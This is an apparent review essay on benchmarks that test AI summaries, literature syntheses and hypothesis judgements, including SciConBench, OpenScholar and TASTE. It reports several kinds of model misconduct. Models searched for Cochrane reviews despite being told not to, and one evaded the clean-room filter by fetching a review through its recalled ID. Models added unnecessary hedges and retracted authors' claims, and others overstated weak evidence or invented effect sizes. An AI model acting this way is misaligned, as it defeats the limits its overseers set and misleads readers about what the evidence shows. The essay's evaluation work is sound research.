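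Specific instructions helped somewhat. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty. Together, these instructions cut the share of altered findings in the news task from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency to overstate, which fits the suspicion that "no inaccuracies" was too vague. About two in five findings still came out either more certain or less certain than in the original.

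Other recent tests give mixed results. Williams had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and told them not to add anything that was not in the trial record. Only one person scored the sample of 51 outputs, rating six kinds of fault from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims scored worst, at 1.55. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, readers rated human summaries more faithful than those of all five models, by up to about half a point on a five-point scale, but found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent.

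In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues, 2026), three physiotherapists rated summaries of expert guidance on knee rehabilitation without knowing who had written each one. They rated summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 about as highly as those by experts. The study covered only two documents, so it could easily have missed a difference. Both documents already made recommendations for patients in general, which left little room for the kind of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee counted.

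### When models weaken claims instead

GPT-5.4's tendency to lower certainty is consistent with *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models revise research papers. The researchers asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. The models received only the paragraph and a sentence saying where in the paper it came from.

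Liao and colleagues call a change defensive if it narrows or questions the authors' claims without support in the text the model received. Another model counted these defensive changes and tracked each of the authors' claims. A claim counted as softened if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision presented it as false, unproven or true only in a narrower form. The table shows results for nine of the twelve models alongside the original paragraphs.

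| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words (results paragraphs) | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
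| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

Liao and colleagues found that the number of unsupported qualifications models added depended heavily on the request. No model added any when asked only to polish the text. Models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some then. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many as it did under the peer-review request. When models wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response, three GPT versions retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%.

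#### Was the caution justified?

A model given only one paragraph of a paper can't tell what the rest of the paper shows, so two PhD students read the full papers and judged GPT-6-astra's changes to 58 claims in one set of revisions. The automatic count had marked 46 of these claims as retracted. The students agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Both described 18 of the changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of those were warranted and one was not. None of the 18 withdrew a claim that both students thought the paper supported. The students identified far fewer retractions than the automatic count did, so the 7.9% in the table may be too high.

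The added qualifications did less well. The students judged 60 that GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had added, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant ones were true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

A model that works from only part of a paper can be too cautious as well as too confident. GPT-6-astra made one unnecessary change because it didn't have the paper's readability scores, which confirmed that plain-language summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more than the others in the study. Without them, it wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

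AI reviewers gave the cautious style higher marks. Two models scored revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns above revisions that were only polished. When another model deleted just the unsupported qualifications, the overall marks fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may be due to lost content. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain. Liao and colleagues warn against using AI reviewers' marks to train models or select revisions without checking whether the evidence supports the qualifications.

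#### Revision is a different task

These results don't show that models have stopped overgeneralising. A model that adds needless doubts to a draft could well drop necessary ones from a summary. The models were revising text for its authors, often with instructions to prepare for criticism, and people who want a summary of a paper rarely give such instructions. A plain request for a summary is more like the request for polishing, which produced no defensive writing. Polishing also keeps nearly every sentence, whereas a summary has to omit most of them, and qualifications are easy to omit.

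A summary would also be wrong if it added doubt that the paper doesn't support. If the doctors in the invented trial concluded that the drug lowers blood pressure, a summary saying they hadn't established this would misreport them. A test of faithfulness should therefore count changes in both directions. Peters and Chin-Yee counted shifts from broad to narrow wording, which were rare, but their three signs wouldn't detect a new doubt about whether a result holds at all.

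### When the paper is wrong

The warranted retractions also show a limit of all these tests. When GPT-6-astra withdrew an overstated claim, it departed from the paper's wording but came closer to what the results supported. Checking a summary against the paper's wording would count that correction as an error and a faithful repetition of the overstatement as a success. The PhD students agreed that at least 20 of the claims they checked were overstated or contradicted by the paper's own results, although all the papers had passed peer review. They mostly checked claims that a model had already challenged, so this doesn't show how common overstatement is.

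The claims in papers may also be getting bolder. Thelwall cites an analysis of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science*, which found that hedging words became less frequent between 1997 and 2021 and linked the decline to a more promotional style of writing.

Checking a summary against a paper's results, as the PhD students did, can reveal a conclusion that goes beyond those results, but not a bad measurement or an unlucky sample. A summary that repeated the invented trial's inflated 10 points would therefore still pass. To find that error, a reader would need other trials of the same drug and a way to combine their results.

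## Tests of literature syntheses against expert reviews

Because a single trial can be wrong, doctors usually turn to a systematic review, in which experts look for every relevant study, judge how reliable each one is and combine the results. These reviews take a long time to write, but AI systems now produce something similar in minutes. Researchers have tested these systems by comparing their answers with what experts wrote on the same questions.

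### OpenScholar

OpenScholar is a free system that answers questions about the scientific literature and cites papers for its claims. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, a research institute, first released it in 2024, and *Nature* published their study of it in February 2026. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers cut 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words, about 234 million in all, and turned each block into a list of numbers that reflects its content.
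2. When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into numbers too and fetches the 100 blocks that match it best. It adds results from a keyword search and a web search.
3. Another model reads each block alongside the question and scores its relevance. The system keeps the best blocks, with no more than three from one paper, and favours papers that other papers cite often.
4. A language model drafts an answer from these blocks and writes up to three comments on its own draft, for example that it lacks results of a certain kind. If a comment points to a gap, the system searches again. The model then revises the draft, one comment at a time.
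5. Finally, the model looks for claims that need a citation and don't have one, and adds it.

Revision didn't always help. When Asai and colleagues had a model compare first drafts with final versions, it chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because the final version was over-edited or repetitive.

They scored citations in two ways. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have one which supports them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and add something to the other citations there. To combine precision *P* and recall *R*, they used a common average called F1,

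F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

which is high only if both are high.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, did very badly on citations when it had to name papers from memory. It made them up 78–90% of the time. People still quote this figure, but it belongs to history. It describes an old model that couldn't look anything up, and a system that searches first can cite documents it has actually found. (Invented references have still reached published papers.)

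#### What the experts preferred

Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on a small model that its developers had trained, and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone only about a third of the time, so most of the improvement came from OpenScholar's searching and revising.

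These rates reflect usefulness more than correctness. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 words in one version and 1,447 in the other, against 424 for the human answers, and that the researchers attributed the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. The human writers could also have covered more if they had spent a day instead of an hour.

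The study's correctness score largely measures coverage. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the journal's press release, reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, another literature-review system, by 5.5%. Those figures match the gaps on 100 computer science questions, where the small version of OpenScholar scored 51.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. The inclusion of points that experts had listed in advance determined 60% of each score, and general qualities such as length and use of citations determined the other 40%. An answer could therefore include every listed point, add a false one and still score well. The press release also reports the researchers' caution that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

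### Why a good citation isn't enough

Asai and colleagues also tested the systems on 208 biomedical claims that experts had marked as supported or contradicted by published evidence. Without retrieving papers, GPT-4o classified 77.8% of them correctly and had a citation score of zero. When it was used in OpenScholar, its citation score rose to 56.5 out of 100, but its accuracy rose only to 81.3%.

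A synthesis can cite a paper accurately and still be wrong, as the invented blood-pressure drug shows. Suppose three larger trials have followed the hospital's, and all of them found a fall of about 5 points. An AI synthesis states that the drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 points and cites the hospital's paper. The citation would be scored as fully correct, because the paper exists, is about the right drug and supports the sentence. But the sentence is wrong given the three larger trials, which the synthesis doesn't mention.

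A system could miss those papers because they are behind a paywall, or because they are too recent to have many citations and its ranking favours well-cited work. OpenScholar may also miss contradicting evidence in its last step, because the model searches only for passages that support sentences it has already written.

No check of the citations, however careful, will catch this error. It takes an independent account of what all the trials show.

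### SciConBench

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compares AI syntheses with systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews many doctors treat as the best available. One review can take more than two years and draw on hundreds of publications. The paper's test, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026 and grows every month as new reviews come out.

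Each Cochrane review states its objectives at the start and its conclusions at the end. Jung and colleagues had a language model turn the objectives into a question and kept the conclusions as the reference answer. One question is about the benefits and risks of giving women medical treatment before surgery for uterine fibroids. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found 92% faithful to the objectives. One flawed question, about stem cell injections for arthritic knees, also included the reviewers' plan to keep their review up to date, which is not a medical matter.

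The main test used 268 reviews that appeared after January 2025, so that none of the eight systems could have been trained on them.

#### The clean room

A system with web access can find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. When this happens, which is called leakage, the test measures the system's ability to search rather than to synthesize. Jung and colleagues told the models not to use Cochrane reviews, but the models searched for them anyway.

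So they built a filter, which they call a clean room, between the models and the web. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's sites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. It also blocks any page that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. The researchers checked 150 filtered and unfiltered results by hand and found that the filter had caught every copy of the target reviews but had let through a few indirect leaks, such as news stories.

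Models can get around such a filter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced one review's identification number from memory and used it to fetch the text from a public database, and the team had to block that route.

Excessive blocking by the filter seems to have been a fairly small problem, even though many papers mention Cochrane only because their authors searched its library. The filter blocked between 1% and 7% of the models' attempts to open a page, but it affected roughly half to four-fifths of Google searches by the systems that relied on them. Most of the blocking therefore happened in Google searches, where leaks were most likely.

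#### Counting facts

To score an answer, a language model first splits it into atomic facts, statements that each carry one piece of information, and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. Two doctors checked 469 of these statements and judged 96.4% of them faithful to the original sentence. In one of the failures, the answer said that "some studies" of melatonin had noted less harm from chemotherapy, and the model turned this into a general association.

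A second model then compares each fact with the Cochrane review and labels it as supported, contradicted or not supported, which means that the review doesn't settle it either way. If an answer contains *n* facts, of which *S* are supported and *C* contradicted, then

precision = (*S* / *n*) × (1 − *C* / *n*)

Recall works in the other direction. If the review's own conclusion contains *m* facts and the answer covers *K* of them, then

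recall = *K* / *m*

and F1 combines the two as before.

Suppose an answer about the blood-pressure drug contains ten facts. The review supports five of them, doesn't mention four, and contradicts one, a statement that the evidence is strong when the reviewers rated it weak. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the answer covers four of the eight facts in the review's conclusion, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.47.

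The formula penalizes contradictions only lightly. If the review had not mentioned the sixth fact, precision would have been 0.50 instead of 0.45. In an answer with 50 facts, getting the main finding backwards would lower the score by only 2% more than adding something irrelevant. Every fact counts the same, whether it is about deaths or a minor side effect.

### How the systems did

The table gives each system's average F1 when it answered from memory, when it could search the whole web, and when it worked in the clean room.

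| System | Memory only | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity; 100 questions) | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
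| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu (Ai2) | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system did worse in the clean room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 with web search but lost 0.085 of that when the filter was on, which suggests that most of the gain came from finding the answer. GPT-5.1 did slightly better from memory than in the clean room, possibly because Cochrane updates its reviews and the training data included an older version. GPT-5.1's roughly 13 searches and page visits per question in the clean room therefore didn't improve its score on this measure.

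DR Tulu came last, although Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents it as building on OpenScholar with multi-step search. It runs on a small model and often failed to follow formatting instructions. It also rarely opened a whole page. About 93% of its requests were searches that return short passages from papers, whereas o3-deep-research divided its time more evenly.

The open-web score is closer to what a user would get in ordinary life, because a system ought to consult the Cochrane review if there is one. The clean-room score is a better guide to questions that nobody has reviewed yet, where a researcher would gain the most from an AI synthesis.

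#### Newer models

In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models in the clean room. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviewers' facts than any other model (recall 0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264).

GPT-6.1-sol's score appears to improve on the earlier best of 0.337, but the comparison is rough because the newer models answered different questions, drawn from 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. Some of those reviews were over a year old by then, so a new model might have been trained on them, and a web filter can't remove what a model learned in training. Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard should make later comparisons fairer because each new model now answers a fixed core set of questions as well as questions from the latest reviews.

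#### Contradictions

Depending on the system and condition, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. These rates depend heavily on answer length. DR Tulu in the clean room had the lowest rate and also the lowest F1, with only about 16 facts per answer. GPT-5.1 on the open web had the highest rate, with about 54 facts per answer, but a smaller share of its facts contradicted the review (4.3%, against 5.3% for DR Tulu).

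As with other long reports, the more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain at least one error. If GPT-5.1's contradictions had been independent, about 91% of its answers would have contained at least one. The actual figure is a little lower, so the contradictions probably cluster somewhat in the same answers.

#### Tools that people already use

Jung and colleagues asked the same 268 questions of two Google products, the AI Overview that appears above search results and the chatbot-like AI Mode, and of OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. No filter prevented these tools from accessing the Cochrane reviews.

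| Tool | F1 | Reviewers' facts covered | Answers with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 33.6% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35.2% | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did about as well as the best system in the main test did on the open web. The questions named the population and treatment and asked for a paragraph weighing the evidence. Patients don't usually type questions like that, and shorter, vaguer ones might lead to different mistakes.

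### What the errors look like

Some contradictions are plain mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, is a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the evidence low or very low.

Other examples are less clear. Jung and colleagues cite an o3-deep-research answer about bleeding inside the brain as getting the direction of an effect wrong. The answer stated that large trials had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery, while the Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and may reduce deaths. These statements could both be true. Open surgery is only one way of removing a clot, and a trial without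 a significant result hasn't shown that there is no benefit. A review that pools many trials can find a benefit that each was too small to detect. The answer was probably misleading, since the question was about surgery in general, but it didn't get the direction of the effect wrong.

The researchers read 20 logs of the models' work to see where the syntheses went wrong. Six contained problems with finding or choosing sources, such as opening old studies when better recent ones were available. Eighteen contained problems with what the model did after choosing its sources. Some models turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even when they had the Cochrane review. Some reported exact effect sizes that were in none of the documents they had retrieved. The sample is small, but it suggests that better search alone won't fix these syntheses. Peters and Chin-Yee found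 similar overstatement in summaries of single papers.

### How much does a low score mean?

An F1 of 0.4 may not be a poor result, because there are reasons to think a competent expert would also score well below 1.

The labels are uncertain. Two doctors compared 129 facts from AI answers with the full reviews and gave the same label only 69% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which statisticians usually call moderate. They agreed more often on recall, 83% of the time. In one recall case, the reviewers had concluded that extra physical rehabilitation after a stroke "may provide added benefits", and the AI answer said that higher doses of therapy generally bring better results. One doctor thought the answer covered the reviewers' point and the other didn't.

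Labels from GPT-5.4-mini, the model that labels the facts in the full test, matched each doctor's labels about as often as the doctors' labels matched each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers tried many settings on the same facts and kept the best one, which slightly inflates the model's measured agreement, and all the facts came from just 13 AI answers. The model also seems to interpret claims more literally than doctors do. For example, it did not count a finding about the common cold as support for a claim about acute sinus infection, though both doctors did. Errors of that kind would lower the scores.

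#### True facts that the review leaves out

A larger problem is that a true statement lowers precision if the review doesn't contain it. An answer about the blood-pressure drug might correctly add how the drug works or what it costs, which Cochrane's reviewers may have had no reason to mention. Because many full reviews are behind a paywall, the labelling model receives only the review's abstract and plain-language summary. Even a fact from the body of the review can therefore count as unsupported.

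This accounts for much of the low precision. In the clean room, between 44% and 70% of each system's facts were "not supported", and only 4% to 8% were contradicted. Among the facts that the reviews either supported or contradicted, o3-deep-research agreed with the reviewers on 88%, and OpenEvidence, with the reviews available to it, agreed on 95%. These percentages overstate accuracy because they leave out any invented claims among the unsupported facts, and the logs show that the models did invent some. Jung and colleagues don't report how many of the unsupported facts were true, but an F1 of 0.34 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the statements were false.

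Recall isn't open to the same objection, since it counts only what the experts thought worth concluding. o3-deep-research covered only 31.5% of the reviewers' facts in the clean room, a real weakness. Some omissions may be a matter of wording, because a fact counts as covered only if the answer expresses the same degree of certainty. Cochrane reviews commonly follow the GRADE convention, in which "may" signals weak evidence. The researchers asked the models to describe the strengths and limits of the evidence but didn't tell them about that convention.

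#### What the 0.95 shows

Jung and colleagues scored the reviewers' own conclusions as if an AI system had written them, to find out how high a score could go. On 100 reviews, the conclusions scored 0.95.

This rules out the worry that the splitting and labelling were so noisy that even a perfect answer would have scored badly. It is also a fair benchmark for tools with open access to the web. Such a tool would have scored close to 0.95 if it had found the Cochrane review and repeated its conclusion, whereas OpenEvidence scored 0.522.

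I don't think the 0.95 does much more than that, because it comes from comparing a text with itself or with an abstract that contains it. The doctors disagreed about paraphrases and near misses, which don't arise when a text is compared with itself. The reviewers' conclusions also can't contain true facts that the review leaves out. A second team of experts who reviewed the same trials independently would choose different details and words, and might rate the evidence differently. They would surely score less than 0.95, but nobody knows whether they would get 0.8 or 0.5. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such human baseline, because a Cochrane review is long, specialised work and experts are hard to recruit to redo one. Without that baseline, the test can rank AI systems and show that they omit and contradict much of what the reviewers concluded, but it can't show how far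 they are from expert level.

### When the experts are the standard

Even a perfect measurement would show only how well a model agrees with Cochrane, whose reviewers can be wrong or out of date. They searched for trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer in April 2025 and published their review on 31 October. The clean room lets a model read anything published before the review, so it could have used six months of research that the reviewers never saw. If its answer differed from theirs as a result, the test would have counted the difference as an error.

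Cases like that are probably uncommon. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that most Cochrane reviews' conclusions stay the same after an update. For a typical question, then, the review's conclusion is the best available stand-in for the truth, and a reader should nearly always choose it over a chatbot's conflicting answer.

Errors that experts share with everyone else are harder to deal with. Suppose the invented drug really lowers blood pressure by 5 points, but the only trials so far are the hospital's and two others like it, all small and all showing a fall of about 10. A careful review would conclude that the drug may lower blood pressure by about 10 points, with low certainty. An AI system that repeated this would get full marks. One that correctly guessed the real figure was nearer 5, because small trials at single hospitals tend to exaggerate effects, would be marked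 as contradicting the review.

The reviewers' sentence accurately reports weak evidence, and an AI system's agreement with it is good evidence that the system has also reported the state of the evidence accurately. But because the system read the same three trials, its agreement is no further evidence for the 10 points.

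## Judging hypotheses before they are tested

If a model proposes that the invented blood-pressure drug will slow memory loss, no paper or review contains the answer. Someone deciding whether to test the idea can still ask whether its premises are true, whether people or models with knowledge of the field rate it as likely, and whether it resembles what researchers choose to work on. If the hypothesis is older, they can also look at the results in later papers. These checks can give different answers, and each provides only indirect evidence about whether the drug slows memory loss.

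### Predicting what later papers report

Backtesting means giving a system only what people knew by a certain date and comparing its predictions with later publications. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthHypo, a backtest built from a database of relations between chemicals, genes and diseases extracted from biomedical papers. Models could consult relations and papers from before 2023. The questions covered only new relations from 2024 onwards that more than one paper had reported.

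Each of the 2,024 questions named two things, such as a chemical and a gene. The model had to choose whether they had a positive relation, a negative relation or no relation. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

| Model | From memory | With earlier relations and papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 39.6% |

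Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would score 41%, so the smallest model had learned almost nothing useful for this task. All four models are from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

The models were better at detecting that two things were related than at identifying how. GPT-4o's F1 for detecting a relation between chemicals and genes was 89.7 out of 100 when it had both kinds of help, but answering "related" every time would score 80, because two-thirds of the pairs were related.

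TruthHypo also gives the model both halves of the hypothesis, whereas a researcher usually wants the model to come up with the idea. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested Theorizer, a program that generates the ideas itself. It reads up to 100 papers on a question about AI research and writes general laws, each with a scope and a list of evidence. It could use papers published up to June 2025. The researchers then searched the next six months of publications for results relevant to the laws, and evaluated 4,554 papers.

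They had a strict rule for what counts as a test, meant to stop a paper from counting as evidence just because it is on the same topic. For each law, a language model lists predictions that should hold if the law is true. For each prediction, it then specifies the relevant measurements, the comparison a paper must report, and the results that would support or contradict the prediction. Under a rule like this, a study that gave the blood-pressure drug to every patient and found that their memories stayed stable wouldn't test the memory hypothesis, because it had no patients without the drug for comparison.

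Jansen and colleagues asked a model for either accurate or novel laws, and had it write them from memory or from papers. The precision of a prediction is the number of papers that support it divided by the number that support or contradict it. A law's precision is the average over its predictions.

| Laws requested | Basis | Precision | Laws that at least one later paper tested | Model's own estimate that its laws are true |
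|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Memory | 0.88 | 45% | 0.79 |
| Accurate | Papers | 0.90 | 51% | 0.83 |
| Novel | Memory | 0.34 | 4% | 0.67 |
| Novel | Papers | 0.61 | 16% | 0.76 |

Reading papers made little difference to how precise the accurate laws were, but a large difference for the novel ones. The 0.34 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 34 laws. The model's confidence fell much less than its precision when it tried to be novel, which suggests that it was overconfident about its more original ideas. This comparison is rough because the confidence figures cover all the laws and the precision figures cover only the tested ones.

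A precision of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because a law that states what most researchers already expect will usually find support. Researchers also tend to publish methods that worked, so a law predicting that some method helps is more likely to be supported. Even among the accurate laws, about half were not tested in six months of papers.

### What a grounding score measures

Nobody can backtest a hypothesis proposed this morning. Xiong and colleagues therefore also tried scoring the reasoning behind each hypothesis. Their tool, KnowHD, splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into atomic claims, searches the earlier papers and relations for each one, and has a model decide whether they fully support it. The score is

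groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a model's hypothesis consists of three claims: a drug lowers blood pressure, high blood pressure speeds up memory loss, and the drug will therefore slow memory loss. If the literature supports only the first two, the hypothesis scores 2/3, the share of its claims that are supported. The third claim is the only new one, and it lowers the score because nobody has tested it. An output that only repeated the first two claims would score 1.

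Even so, hypotheses with high groundedness scores were more often correct. GPT-4o-mini was right on 61% of the chemical and gene questions when it had both kinds of help, and on 73% of those where its groundedness was above 80%. A hypothesis with invented premises is presumably less likely to be true. When GPT-4o-mini wrote five hypotheses for each question and the researchers kept the best grounded one, its accuracy over all the questions rose from 59.9% to 63.4%. Without outside documents, a majority vote among the five did slightly better than choosing by groundedness.

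Xiong and colleagues also tried the score on open-ended hypotheses. From each of 54 pairs, made up of one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, two experts picked the one they thought more likely to be true. They favoured the well-grounded one 59% of the time. Xiong and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but if we count each pair once, random guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Nobody had tested these hypotheses, so the experts were also judging plausibility, and the result shows at most that two measures of plausibility tend to agree.

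### Recognising the hypothesis that experts pursued

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested whether a model can pick out the hypothesis that researchers actually worked on. For each of 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines, they gave the model the background, the research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own.

They compared two ways of getting a judgement. The usual way is to ask. They gave GPT-5 all 16 candidates and told it to name the five most plausible in order. The other way never asks for an opinion. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Rajwal and colleagues fed each candidate to a model after the background and question, and measured how surprising the model found its words on average:

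surprise = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*(word 1) + … + log *p*(word *n*)]

where *n* is the number of words (strictly, words or pieces of words) and each *p* is the probability the model gave to that word after reading everything before it. The candidate with the lowest surprise wins. A second version skips the conversion to probabilities and averages the logits themselves. Both need access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers used seven smaller models that anyone can download.

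| Method | Real hypothesis ranked first | Real hypothesis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 6.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5, asked to rank | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Seven small models, probabilities | 33.1% | 62.1% |
| Seven small models, logits | 32.8% | 59.4% |
| Best combination (Llama 3.2 1B, logits) | 53.1% | 77.4% |

The last row is the best of 14 combinations, chosen after the results were in, so it probably overstates performance. It is also odd that the smallest model did best, since a model with a billion weights is unlikely to understand twelve sciences better than GPT-5 does. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the real hypotheses may be better written than the alternatives, in which case a low surprise score partly measures good prose. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the best two models finished training before the papers came out.

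Rajwal and colleagues also report that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above a rival only 37.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. The scoring method seems to explain this. Whenever GPT-5 left the real hypothesis out of its top five, they counted it as losing to all 15 rivals, including the ten that GPT-5 had also left out. If the real hypothesis were instead counted as beating half of those ten on average, the figure would be about 57%. GPT-5 still did poorly, but the study tried only one prompt on one model from 2025, so it doesn't show that asking a model is generally the worse method.

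### Judging with and without the results

A model can also judge one claim at a time. Mohammadi and colleagues tested models on judging whether claims were feasible, and the models often did worse after reading descriptions of experiments. The researchers also showed them experimental outcomes. The table gives the models' accuracy on a set of feasible and infeasible claims.

| Model | Claim only | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
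|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that giving models experimental outcomes tends to help. Outcomes clearly do less harm than descriptions of experiments, but the largest gain over the claim alone was 4 points, and two models got slightly worse. Models that saw the outcomes were not really judging in advance anymore, and they were still wrong about a third of the time, so a lack of data can't fully explain their mistakes. They may have misread the outcomes, or the extracted outcomes may have left out something important.

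A second set of claims helps explain why descriptions of experiments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the mixed set. Every claim in the second set had support in the literature, so a model that called everything feasible would score 100%. On this set, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 98%. They probably made GPT-4o more likely to call any claim feasible. This matters for AI hypotheses, which often come with a proposed experiment but never with its outcome. A model judging such a hypothesis may approve it partly because it comes with a description of a test.

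### Experts as the standard

Model judges may be unreliable, so researchers could compare their judgments with those of experienced people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers to score them. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

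The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Discussion raised agreement to 68% when the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferences on those pairs 77% of the time.

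The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs. The other models did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

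A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. More time might well improve both, but it wouldn't show which proposals were better, because nobody carried them out.

#### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did carry ideas out. Earlier studies had found that reviewers sometimes rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, gave each one an idea at random, written by either an expert or a language model, and had them do the research. Reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the idea and the finished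 project:

| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

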